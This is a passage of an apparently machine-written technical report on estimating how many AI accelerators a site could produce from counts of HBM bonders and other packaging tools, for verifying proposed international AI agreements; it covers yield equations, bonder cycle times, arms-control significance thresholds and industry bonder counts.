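# Estimating AI accelerator output from counts of packaging tools

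## What is being counted, and how an accelerator is packaged

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running artificial intelligence models. The finished device is a package that holds one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and several stacks of memory. Packaging is the manufacturing stage that joins these parts and mounts them on a small board. It needs specialised machines and materials, and an outside observer can count some of them through inspections, purchase records or a state's declarations.

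Such counts would matter under the agreements that some researchers have proposed to limit AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing accelerators, track new ones through production and monitor their use. A state might try to evade such an agreement by building more accelerators than it declared. A verifier who knew how many packaging tools the state had might then want to estimate how many accelerators those tools could have made.

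### From memory dies to a finished accelerator

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked on a base die. Memory makers etch narrow holes into a DRAM wafer, a silicon disc that carries many dies, and fill the holes with copper so that power and signals can pass vertically between layers. They then grind the wafer thin and cut it up. Stacks with more layers need thinner dies to stay the same height. For its 12-layer HBM3, the South Korean memory maker SK hynix made the dies 40% thinner than before, so that the stack would be no taller than the 8-layer version.

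A thermocompression (TC) bonder then builds the stack by aligning each die with the one below to within a few micrometres and joining the two with heat and pressure. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes stacks of 8 or 12 DRAM dies on a base die, for a total of 9 or 13 layers. SK hynix has 12-high stacks of HBM4, a newer generation, in production and is qualifying a 16-high version, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

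Manufacturers use the bonder differently. Samsung and Micron place a film between the dies and complete every joint in the bonder, layer by layer. SK hynix stacks the dies using brief, intense heat, then melts the solder of many stacks in one batch and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. It tests each finished stack before packaging, since a defective one would waste expensive space on the next component.

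An interposer is a thin layer of wiring on which logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side. One stack of HBM3E memory, the generation before HBM4, needs more than a thousand wires to the neighbouring processor, and an ordinary circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense. The leading process for mounting chips on an interposer is Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. TSMC's *CoWoS®* lists three variants, with interposers made of silicon, of polymer and copper, or of moulding compound with small silicon bridges inside.

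Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) describe the steps for the silicon variant in *AI Expansion*. A foundry makes a wafer of interposers, which contain metal wiring but no transistors. A machine places logic dies and memory stacks on the wafer, an oven melts the solder beneath them, and resin fills the gaps and encases the chips. The plant then turns the wafer over and grinds it to a thickness of about 100 micrometres, which exposes the vertical connections on its back. It adds solder bumps there and then cuts the wafer into separate pieces. Many accelerators therefore share one wafer for most of the process, and analysts quote CoWoS capacity in wafers per month.

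Each piece goes onto an ABF substrate, a multilayer board insulated with Ajinomoto build-up film. The substrate links the fine connections of the interposer to the coarser ones of a server's circuit board. Once the package passes a final test, it counts as one accelerator.

### What each count limits

Bonders limit the number of memory stacks a site can build. Interposer wafers limit the number of packages it can start, and substrates limit the number it can finish, because every accelerator needs one substrate. The lowest of these limits determines the site's maximum output.

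A limit based on one packaging step applies only to accelerators that need that step, which is a serious restriction for bonders. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip production, expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026. About 750,000 of them use a lower-bandwidth memory instead of HBM, and roughly 510,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, so even a perfect count of the memory bonders in China would cap only about a sixth of Huawei's production. All 1.5 million need substrates, which is a good reason to count more than one component.

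A bonder count can also be too high, because some bonders don't build memory. Hanmi Semiconductor, the South Korean firm that dominates the market for HBM bonders, has introduced TC bonders that place processors and memory stacks on an interposer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time*. A verifier working from purchase records would have to identify and exclude these machines.

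### The basic equation

For a site where every bonder builds memory, the estimate takes two steps. Stacks per year equal the number of tools, times bonds per hour, times the 8,760 hours in a year, times utilization, times stack yield, divided by stack height. Accelerators per year equal those stacks times packaging yield, divided by the number of stacks in each accelerator. In symbols:

S = (T × b × 8,760 × u × y₁) / h

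A = (S × y₂) / k

| Symbol | Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S | Stacks per year | HBM stacks that pass final test |
| A | Accelerators per year | Finished packages that pass final test |
| T | Tools | TC bonders building memory |
| b | Bonds per hour | Dies one bonder places in an hour of productive running |
| u | Utilization | Share of calendar hours in which a tool does productive work |
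| y₁ | Stack yield | Share of started stacks that pass final test |
| h | Stack height | DRAM dies in one stack |
| y₂ | Packaging yield | Share of started packages that pass final test |
| k | Stacks per accelerator | HBM stacks in one package |

Multiplying the number of tools by bonds per hour and by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives the number of dies the site would place in a year if it never stopped. Multiplying that by utilization gives the number it does place, and dividing by stack height gives the number of stacks. Stack height counts only the DRAM dies, not the base die, because a 12-high stack has 13 layers but 12 joints.

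Since the factors multiply, a proportional error in any one of them produces the same proportional error in the estimate. If the verifier sets utilization 10% too high, the estimate of accelerators will also be 10% too high. Counting every tool correctly removes only the error in T.

The equation simplifies by treating all bonders as equally fast and assuming that a failed stack has used up a full set of dies. It also ignores delay. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the group's data on chip components, assumes that memory enters the packaging line about eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Some accelerators that leave a plant in January therefore contain memory from the year before.

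Epoch AI uses the same relations in the opposite direction. It calculates how much memory and how many interposer wafers were used from estimates of how many chips each designer produced, allowing for packages that failed. Reversing its interposer formula provides a check on the bonder estimate: the number of accelerators equals interposer wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield.

### Capacity and output

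Capacity is what the tools could make in a year, and output is what they did make. The equation gives capacity when it uses the highest utilization a plant could sustain, and output when it uses the hours the tools actually worked. A tool count is evidence only of capacity, because idle and busy bonders look much the same on an inventory.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of production capacity could serve as a model. It defines capacity as the "annual quantitative potential" for manufacturing a chemical and equates this with nameplate capacity, the output demonstrated by one or more test runs under conditions chosen for maximum quantity. Where no such figure exists, the Convention uses design capacity, which is a theoretical calculation. An estimate for a packaging site that relies on the bonder manufacturer's specifications resembles a design capacity. A supervised test run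 at the site would come closer to a nameplate figure and would probably be more credible to a suspicious party.

The gap between capacity and output leaves room for cheating. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a state that declares its chip-making machines accurately but under-reports what they produce. A tool count cannot detect this, but it does put an upper limit on the hidden output, equal to the site's capacity minus its declared output. This limit does not hold if the state has installed undeclared machines, which the paper also considers.

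The gap between packaging capacity and its use can change quickly, even in a busy industry. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers of accelerators (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used 99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second, when TSMC was expanding fast. An analyst who assumed that these designers used all of the capacity would have overestimated their use by about 1% in the first quarter and 20% in the second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats the remainder as a residual that may include other designers' chips, idle capacity, inventory and errors in the model.

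### Why packaging is worth watching

A verifier could instead try to count the advanced logic wafers that accelerators also need, but most of those wafers end up in other products. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM, about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and only about 10% of its advanced logic capacity. A separate Epoch AI calculation gives slightly higher shares, more than 90% for both HBM and CoWoS and about 12% for logic, because it compares the chips with supply from an earlier period, when supply was smaller.

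According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), manufacturers produce HBM and advanced packaging almost exclusively for AI, while leading-edge logic also goes into smartphones, personal computers and networking equipment. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four accelerator designers together. A few thousand unexplained interposer wafers would therefore be much harder to account for than the same number of logic wafers, which could have gone into phones.

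The 90% figure measures HBM by value, and prices differ between generations, so the share of physical stacks could be somewhat different. The figure also covers only four American designers. Part of the remaining 10% went into accelerators from other firms, so AI's total share of HBM is higher.

Packaging also involves few firms. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM, and TSMC has no rival in CoWoS at comparable scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes it technically feasible to monitor production, but sets aside commercial and sovereignty objections, which could be considerable. The concentration may not last. Epoch AI's projections for Huawei assume that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

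### A site with 100 bonders

Suppose that inspectors find 100 TC bonders at one site, all of them building HBM. That would be a large but plausible installation. In December 2025 TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed a Korean press report that SK hynix would probably order about 100 bonders the following March for HBM4. Other reported orders have been smaller, at around 50 for Micron (TrendForce, 2025) and about 15 for SK hynix (TrendForce, 2026). At reported prices of 3 to 4 billion won each, 100 bonders would cost 300 to 400 billion won, or 200 to 300 million US dollars at 2025 exchange rates, which most governments with an interest in AI could afford.

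Inspectors would need to agree on what counts as one bonder. SK hynix has ordered seven machines with two bonding heads each from ASMPT, a Singapore-based supplier. In this example, a bonder is a whole machine, and bonds per hour is the total for all its heads. Multiplying the number of two-headed machines by the speed of a single head would halve the estimate.

Let the memory go into accelerators like Nvidia's Blackwell, which combines two logic dies with eight HBM stacks, and let each stack be 12 dies high. One accelerator then requires 8 × 12 = 96 die placements. The 100 bonders have 876,000 machine-hours in a year between them, and 876,000 divided by 96 is 9,125. If the site can obtain all the logic dies, interposers and substrates it needs, the equation reduces to:

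A = 9,125 × b × u × y₁ × y₂

Every die per hour of bonder speed is therefore worth 9,125 accelerators a year, before any allowance for idle time and defective products.

The result depends heavily on which accelerator the site is making. Huawei's older Ascend 910B has four memory stacks. If each is 8 dies high, one accelerator requires 32 placements, and the same 100 bonders could supply memory for three times as many accelerators. Each 910B is far less powerful than a Blackwell, so a verifier comparing sites also needs a common unit of computing power. Analysts often use the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators for 2026 amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents.

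## How many hidden accelerators would matter

How precise an estimate of a site's output needs to be depends on how many hidden accelerators a verifier wants to find. An error of 50,000 accelerators would conceal a hidden stock of 10,000, but would hardly matter in a search for a million. The verifier should choose the quantity to look for before making the estimate, because it is tempting afterwards to treat whatever amount the method can detect as the amount that matters.

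### Militarily significant violations

Arms control negotiators faced the same problem with missiles. The US standard is "effective verification", which writers usually credit to Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan. Nitze explained it in a speech on 15 December 1987, a week after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He said the United States wanted to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way" and, if it had, to find out "in time to respond as necessary". A copy of the speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988).

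Nitze presented this as what Reagan meant by the term, but the idea was older. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on the 1979 strategic arms treaty, had already called for the ability to detect secret deployments "in numbers that would be strategically significant", with enough warning to react.

The standard tolerates some cheating. Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a few missiles. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on its territory. But Soviet forces could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, so he concluded that a hidden force could not remain militarily significant.

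Critics doubted this. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations of earlier agreements had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile as an example. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that Senator Jesse Helms had cited classified data suggesting that the Soviet Union had up to 300 missiles beyond the 650 it had declared, an excess of almost half. Nitze replied that the declaration was, on the whole, within the range of US intelligence estimates. The Senate approved the treaty a few months later.

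Nitze's argument is weaker for accelerators. A hidden data centre needs power, cooling and staff, but its owner can use it every day without doing anything as visible as a missile test. A verifier therefore has less reason to dismiss a small hidden stock as useless.

Whether cheating is significant also depends on the verifier's own forces. Gottemoeller (2010), who had led the US negotiating team, told senators in *Congressional Testimony on the New START Treaty* that even large-scale Russian cheating would not affect the ability of US submarines and heavy bombers to survive an attack and respond. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Defense Secretary Robert Gates had also concluded that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" under the treaty. Gottemoeller did not say how many warheads would make cheating significant.

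### The IAEA's significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. The figures allow for material that a state would lose during manufacture.

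The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. They assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. According to IAEA guidance quoted in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match this conversion time.

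The inspection goal for a nuclear plant therefore has a quantity component and a timeliness component. Inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity over a full accounting period, even a little at a time. They must also check periodically for the sudden removal of a significant quantity. The operator of a packaging plant could cheat in similar ways, by diverting a few accelerators from every batch or running a whole line in secret for a few months.

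Computing power has no physical threshold like the minimum amount of fissile material needed for a bomb, because half as many accelerators can in principle do the same calculation in twice the time. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to choose a significant quantity themselves.

### Thresholds in proposed AI agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals in an appendix. Four focus on verification methods and set no threshold. One of these, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), suggests using inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images to find hidden data centres.

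The other four proposals, all from 2025, do set limits. They come from Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues (*A Narrow Path*), and Anthony Aguirre (*Keep the Future Human*). All four limit the total floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, and three also limit the size of computing clusters. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* express cluster size in operations per second. These limits can be converted to H100-equivalents by dividing by the H100's peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the reference value in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

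| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Clusters prohibited above (H100-equivalents) | Clusters monitored or licensed above (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | No figure | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 5,000 | About 50 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 50,000 | About 500 |

The limits on training differ by a factor of 1,000 and the ceilings on clusters by a factor of 10. The converted figures would double if the proposals were referring to 16-bit operations, which the H100 performs at half the speed.

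None of these numbers is an estimate of how many hidden accelerators would matter militarily. The threshold of 16 determines which clusters must be supervised. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* quotes the rule as applying to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above that size. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could enforce such a rule at a data centre, but they could not tell from a count of packaging tools that 17 accelerators were missing from a plant that makes tens of thousands.

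Koopmanschap and Barten also ask how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. They rely on a test in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that a single analysis is weak evidence for the 10-megawatt figure.

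Koopmanschap and Barten consider it difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but do not rule it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much, so a state might be able to generate the power covertly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses the same size for a hidden training cluster and estimates that it would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Newer chips would need less power for the same amount of computing, since computing power per watt has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

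A US export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, would have limited many countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). That limit applied to legal imports, so it is little help in judging how much hidden computing power would be dangerous.

### Why no single figure will do

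How much a hidden stock matters depends partly on how many accelerators everyone else has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total computing power, 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Another 100,000 would add less than 4%. If an agreement had first required both sides to dismantle most of their accelerators, the same 100,000 could put their owner in the lead.

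Scher and colleagues argue instead that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. The dispute is about the purpose of the agreement. A government worried about losing a military advantage should compare the hidden stock with its own. But if it worries that anyone at all might train a dangerous system, it should ask whether the hidden stock is large enough to train one, regardless of how many chips it has itself.

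Any secret production would add to the older chips that are already hidden, which tool counts cannot find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed US–Chinese agreement whose designers expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips. If the other 1.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide went untraced, about 300,000 would stay hidden.

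How many hidden accelerators would matter also depends on their intended use. A large training run needs many accelerators working closely together for weeks or months. Inference, which means running a trained model, can use smaller groups of chips in many locations. Even a scattered stock of chips could therefore be dangerous once someone has trained a system capable of catastrophic harm. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement mainly to prevent training, and they warn that governments would then have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures.

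The distinction between training and inference chips is also becoming less clear. IFP's *The H20 Problem* points out that developers now use inference chips to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. A verifier who ignored inference chips would miss part of a rival's capacity to build new models.

Any figure also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a project that needs 1 million H100-equivalents today would need about 100,000 in a little over two years, and 10,000 two years after that. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. Their proposal would restrict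 research partly to stop this decline.

### Three test quantities

No agreed figure exists, so an estimate is worth testing against several: 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents. Satellites begin to miss data centres at roughly 10,000. Teague and colleagues chose 100,000 as the size of a secret training cluster, and 1 million is more than a third of China's estimated total. Each tenfold step down corresponds to about two years of progress at the historical rate.

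A tool count gives a number of accelerators, which the verifier has to convert into computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 with the computing power of 23 million H100s, an average of 3.9 H100-equivalents each. Huawei's expected total of 880,000 H100-equivalents averages only 0.59 per Ascend. A verifier who mistook one company's products for the other's would misjudge their computing power by a factor of between six and seven, even with a perfect count.

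The last column below shows how long each stock would take to perform 10²⁷ operations, the highest training limit in the four proposals. It assumes the same number of operations per chip per day as Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, where 27 million H100-equivalents perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

| H100-equivalents | Nvidia accelerators, 2026 average | Huawei Ascends, 2026 average | Days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
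|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 17,000 | 900 |
| 100,000 | 26,000 | 170,000 | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 260,000 | 1,700,000 | 9 |

These times play the same role as the IAEA's conversion times. They are somewhat short because they assume that the chips run at about 65% of their peak 8-bit speed. At the 50% that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs, each would be about 30% longer. Even at 50%, 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the limit in about four months, before a verifier who estimates output once a year might notice anything missing. Under the stricter limit of 10²⁴ operations, even the smallest stock would need only about a day, so the verifier would have to find the accelerators before anyone switched them on.

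The H100-equivalent compares chips' specifications on paper. It leaves out memory, networking and software, which all affect how much useful work a chip does. Epoch AI thinks the H100-equivalent figure probably overstates Huawei's real performance, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

Hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 0.4% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, but 11% of Huawei's. Huawei could not hide 1 million from that year's production because it will not make that many.

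For the site with 100 bonders, the middle quantity means 26,000 Nvidia-type accelerators. To make them in one year, the site would need each bonder to place an average of 2.8 dies per hour, every hour of the year, counting only dies that end up in working accelerators. The largest quantity would require about 28 per hour, and the smallest about 0.3.

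## How many memory stacks a bonder can build

To build the largest test quantity, each of 100 bonders would have to place about 28 dies an hour. Commercial bonders place hundreds, so 100 machines could easily build it. The exact speed still matters, because a bonder twice as fast builds twice as many stacks. Published speeds range from 500 to 3,500 dies an hour, depending on the machine, the process and how the publisher defines speed.

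### One bonding cycle

The bonder picks up one die, turns it over and passes it to the bond head. The head carries the die to the stack, aligns it with the one below and presses it down. A heater in the head melts the solder between the two dies, and the head holds them in place until the solder cools and sets. It then releases the die and goes back for another.

Heating and cooling take up most of the cycle. Kulicke and Soffa, a manufacturer of bonding machines, broke down the cycle time in a conference presentation, *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016). Its example uses non-conductive film, the bonding process that Samsung and Micron use. The last column below shows the company's percentages applied to a 5.8-second cycle, which corresponds to one of the speeds in the presentation.

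| Stage | Share of cycle | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 40% | 2.3 |
| Cooling | 31% | 1.8 |
| Moving to pick up and align the die | 14% | 0.8 |
| Aligning | 5% | 0.3 |
| Handling the substrate | 4% | 0.2 |
| Transferring the die to the head | 3% | 0.2 |
| Moving to the bonding position | 3% | 0.2 |

The company's heater can raise the temperature by 350 °C per second, so going from 80 °C to about 300 °C should take 0.6 seconds. The head probably spends the rest of the heating stage keeping the die hot while the solder melts and the film flows into the gaps and hardens. Cooling is slower, at about 125 °C per second. The head has to cool to 80 °C before it picks up the next die, because above that temperature the film on the die becomes sticky and easy to damage. Kulicke and Soffa developed a way to pick up dies at 150 °C instead, which shortened the cycle to 4.2 seconds.

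### From seconds to bonds per hour

Some bonders have two heads that work in parallel. Bonds per hour therefore depend on both the cycle time and the number of heads:

b = (3,600 × heads) / seconds per cycle

A two-headed machine with a 5.8-second cycle places about 1,240 dies an hour, and a single-headed one places half as many. Kulicke and Soffa's figures are for two heads. *Advanced Packaging Part 3* (Patel, 2022), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a more recent range of 500 to 1,000 dies an hour for an advanced TC bonder.

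| Process or condition | Source of figure | Dies per hour |
|---|---|---|
| "Sprint" speed in the specification | Kulicke and Soffa, 2016 | 3,500 |
| Film, next die picked up at 150 °C | Kulicke and Soffa, 2016 | 1,726 |
| Film, next die picked up at 80 °C | Kulicke and Soffa, 2016 | 1,236 |
| No film, flux printed on the surface below | Kulicke and Soffa, 2016 | About 1,500 |
| No film, each die dipped in flux | Kulicke and Soffa, 2016 | About 1,000 |
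| TC bonding in general | Patel, 2022 | 500–1,000 |

Flux is a chemical that removes oxide from the solder so it joins properly. In the two processes without film, the bonder still completes each joint, and the plant fills the gaps between dies later.

The bonder's top speed of 3,500 dies an hour is of little use for estimating output. It would give each head about two seconds per die, which is less than the heating stage alone takes with film. Inspectors who copied this number from a specification sheet would overestimate a film line's output by a factor of almost three.

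The other 2016 figures are more realistic, but they are a manufacturer's figures for its own machines, and they date from when the first generation of HBM was in volume production and the second was just starting. Kulicke and Soffa expected film bonding to exceed 2,000 dies an hour, yet six years later Patel's range was half that or less. Patel notes that speeds vary widely because manufacturers trade speed for accuracy, and HBM needs a great deal of accuracy.

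Patel's range is probably the better starting point, since it is more recent and comes from an analyst who doesn't sell the machines. However, it covers TC bonders of all kinds, not just those used for memory, and includes those Intel uses to package processors.

### Tacking dies and bonding them fully

The same bonder can work at very different speeds depending on the process. SK hynix's process, mass reflow with moulded underfill, saves time because the bonder only tacks each die in place, and an oven forms the joints later.

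SK hynix, which developed the reflow method, describes it as more efficient than film. In *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a white paper from the bonder supplier ASMPT, Eitan lists film's disadvantages as lower throughput and higher cost, and its advantages as better control of warping and of the gap between dies. Patel and colleagues also consider the reflow process far more productive. None of these three sources gives a speed in dies per hour.

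Few cycle times for tacking have been published, but the breakdown for film allows a rough estimate. If the head heated each die just as hot but did not hold it there, the cycle would fall from 5.8 seconds to about 4. Less heating could shorten it further, but the movements alone take about 1.7 seconds. Tacking should therefore take between 2 and 4 seconds per die, compared with 4 to 6 seconds for film. At those speeds, a two-headed machine would place 1,800 to 3,600 dies an hour instead of 1,200 to 1,800.

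These are ideal speeds, and the true difference may be smaller. Dipping each die in flux, for example, adds more than half a second to the cycle. Even so, a verifier who confused the two processes could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The type of bonder a plant has does not show whether it uses reflow or film. Hanmi's TC bonders work with both, according to TrendForce, and the company has supplied them to SK hynix for reflow and to Micron for film. Inspectors would have to look for other evidence, such as rolls of film or the ovens and moulding equipment that reflow requires. Counting the ovens would not reveal how much a plant produces, because they are cheap and one oven can handle the output of many placement machines.

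A manufacturer might also change its process. SK hynix spent the last quarter of 2025 evaluating bonding without flux, which it aimed to use for all production of its 16-high HBM4. TrendForce reported that the results fell short of expectations and that the company will keep its current process for the 16-high versions of both HBM4 and its successor, HBM4E. If the evaluation had gone better, the same bonders might have had a different cycle time within a year or two.

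### Taller stacks and thinner dies

A 12-high stack needs 12 bonds and a 16-high stack needs 16. If a line moves from 8-high to 16-high stacks and its bonders keep the same speed, it will make half as many stacks. Its output in gigabytes won't change, because each stack contains twice as many dies.

Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB of memory and its B300 has 288 GB, each in eight stacks. With 3 GB dies, the B200's stacks are 8 dies high and the B300's are 12. A B200 needs 64 die placements and a B300 needs 96, so the same bonders can supply memory for 50% more B200s than B300s. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 accounted for 63% of sales by the end of 2025. If the rest had all been B200s, the average accelerator would have needed 84 placements, and a verifier who assumed 96 would have underestimated the number of accelerators by about 12%.

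A state short of bonders could use them to build more accelerators by giving each one shorter memory stacks. Each accelerator would have less memory, which would make it less useful for large models, but its peak computing speed would be the same. An estimate based on the tallest stacks available would miss a third or more of the accelerators.

Taller stacks also use thinner dies, which may slow the bonder down. The standard stack height was 720 micrometres for HBM3E and rose to 775 for HBM4. If that height is divided evenly among the layers, including the base die, each die and the gap beneath it take up about 55 micrometres in a 12-high HBM3E stack and about 46 in a 16-high HBM4 stack. The dies in the middle are thinner still, because the top die has to be thick enough to survive later handling. Thin dies warp and break more easily, so the bonder has to handle them more gently.

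HBM4 also doubles the number of data connections per stack, from 1,024 to 2,048 (TrendForce, 2025). More connections in a similar area leave less room for error. Eitan expects placement accuracy in 16-high stacks to improve from within 2 micrometres to within 0.8.

It is hard to say how much time the extra precision adds, but Kulicke and Soffa's breakdown suggests a limit. Aligning the die and moving the head take up 22% of the film cycle, so if HBM4 doubled the time for these steps, the cycle would be 22% longer and the bonder would place 18% fewer dies. Longer heating would matter more, since making the heating stage alone 50% longer would lengthen the cycle by 20%.

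Newer machines may make up for some of this. ASMPT says its next bond heads will heat and cool faster, and Chiang (2026) reports in *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* that Hanmi is preparing a new model for 2027. A verifier would need a separate speed for each model and each type of memory, and would have to update these speeds every few years.

### Checking the speed against world output

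The figures so far describe what a bonder can do under good conditions. An analyst can estimate what bonders achieve in practice by dividing the number of memory dies the industry sold in a year by the number of machines that placed them. The data for 2025 are good enough to try this, although several inputs are forecasts or guesses.

The usual way to find the number of stacks is to divide the market's value by the price per gigabyte and then by the gigabytes per stack. Micron put the 2025 HBM market at $35 billion. According to Epoch AI, HBM2e, an older generation, cost about $12 to $15 per gigabyte. At those prices, $35 billion would buy 2.3 to 2.9 billion gigabytes. Most of the memory sold in 2025 was newer and probably cost more per gigabyte, so the number of gigabytes sold should be lower.

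TrendForce's forecasts allow a second estimate. In May 2025 it expected HBM shipments to exceed 30 billion gigabits in 2026, and in October TrendForce (2025) expected consumption to grow by 70% in 2026. Together these imply about 17.6 billion gigabits in 2025, or 2.2 billion gigabytes. The average price would then be a plausible $16 per gigabyte, slightly above the price of HBM2e. The total could easily be wrong by 20%, because the forecasts were made five months apart and one is for shipments while the other is for consumption.

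Converting gigabytes to stacks requires knowing the product mix. TrendForce had earlier forecast that HBM3E would make up more than 80% of demand in 2025, with 12-high stacks accounting for more than half, according to TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns*. Suppose that half of all the memory came in 12-high stacks of 36 GB, 30% in 8-high stacks of 24 GB, and 20% in older 8-high stacks of 16 GB. World output would then have been about 86 million stacks, containing about 800 million DRAM dies.

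The mix of 8-high and 12-high stacks affects the number of dies less than the number of stacks. Both heights of HBM3E use the same type of die, so 2.2 billion gigabytes requires roughly the same number of placements with any mix. Using an older product's price would cause a much larger error. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung sold about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 for around $1.4 billion, or $200 per stack. Dividing the 2025 market by that price would give 175 million stacks, twice as many as the mix above, because those older stacks were smaller and cheaper.

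### How many bonders the industry has

The number of bonders is less certain than the number of dies. Memory makers do not publish it, so an analyst has to estimate it from sales and prices. The only explicit count comes from the market research vendor MarketPublishers, which reports that 152 bonders for HBM were sold in 2024 at an average of $1.2 million each. The total of about $180 million seems too low, because SEMES, a Samsung subsidiary that makes bonders, was aiming for roughly that much in sales by itself, which would have left none for Hanmi.

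Larger totals come from news reports about the suppliers. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor, Steady Orders for HBM TC Bonder* put SK hynix's total orders from Hanmi at 358.7 billion won by June 2024. Hanmi sold $247.7 million of HBM bonders in the first three quarters of 2025, or 71.2% of the market, according to figures from the research firm TechInsights cited in The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year*. That implies sales of about $348 million by all suppliers. Hanmi's revenue fell by half in the fourth quarter, according to Digital Today. If the whole market slowed similarly, total sales for the year were about $400 million, or 590 billion won.

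The table converts these amounts into numbers of machines. The lower number in each range assumes 3 billion won per bonder, the approximate price in a Hanmi order that TrendForce reported in June 2026. The higher number assumes 1.7 billion won, MarketPublishers' average for 2024.

| Purchases | Reported amount | Estimated bonders |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix from Hanmi, to June 2024 | 358.7 billion won | 120–210 |
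| SEMES sales, 2024 | 250 billion won (target) | 80–150 |
| Micron from Hanmi, 2024 | "Dozens" of machines | 25–50 |
| All suppliers, 2025 | About 590 billion won | 200–350 |
| Total at the end of 2025 | | 425–760 |

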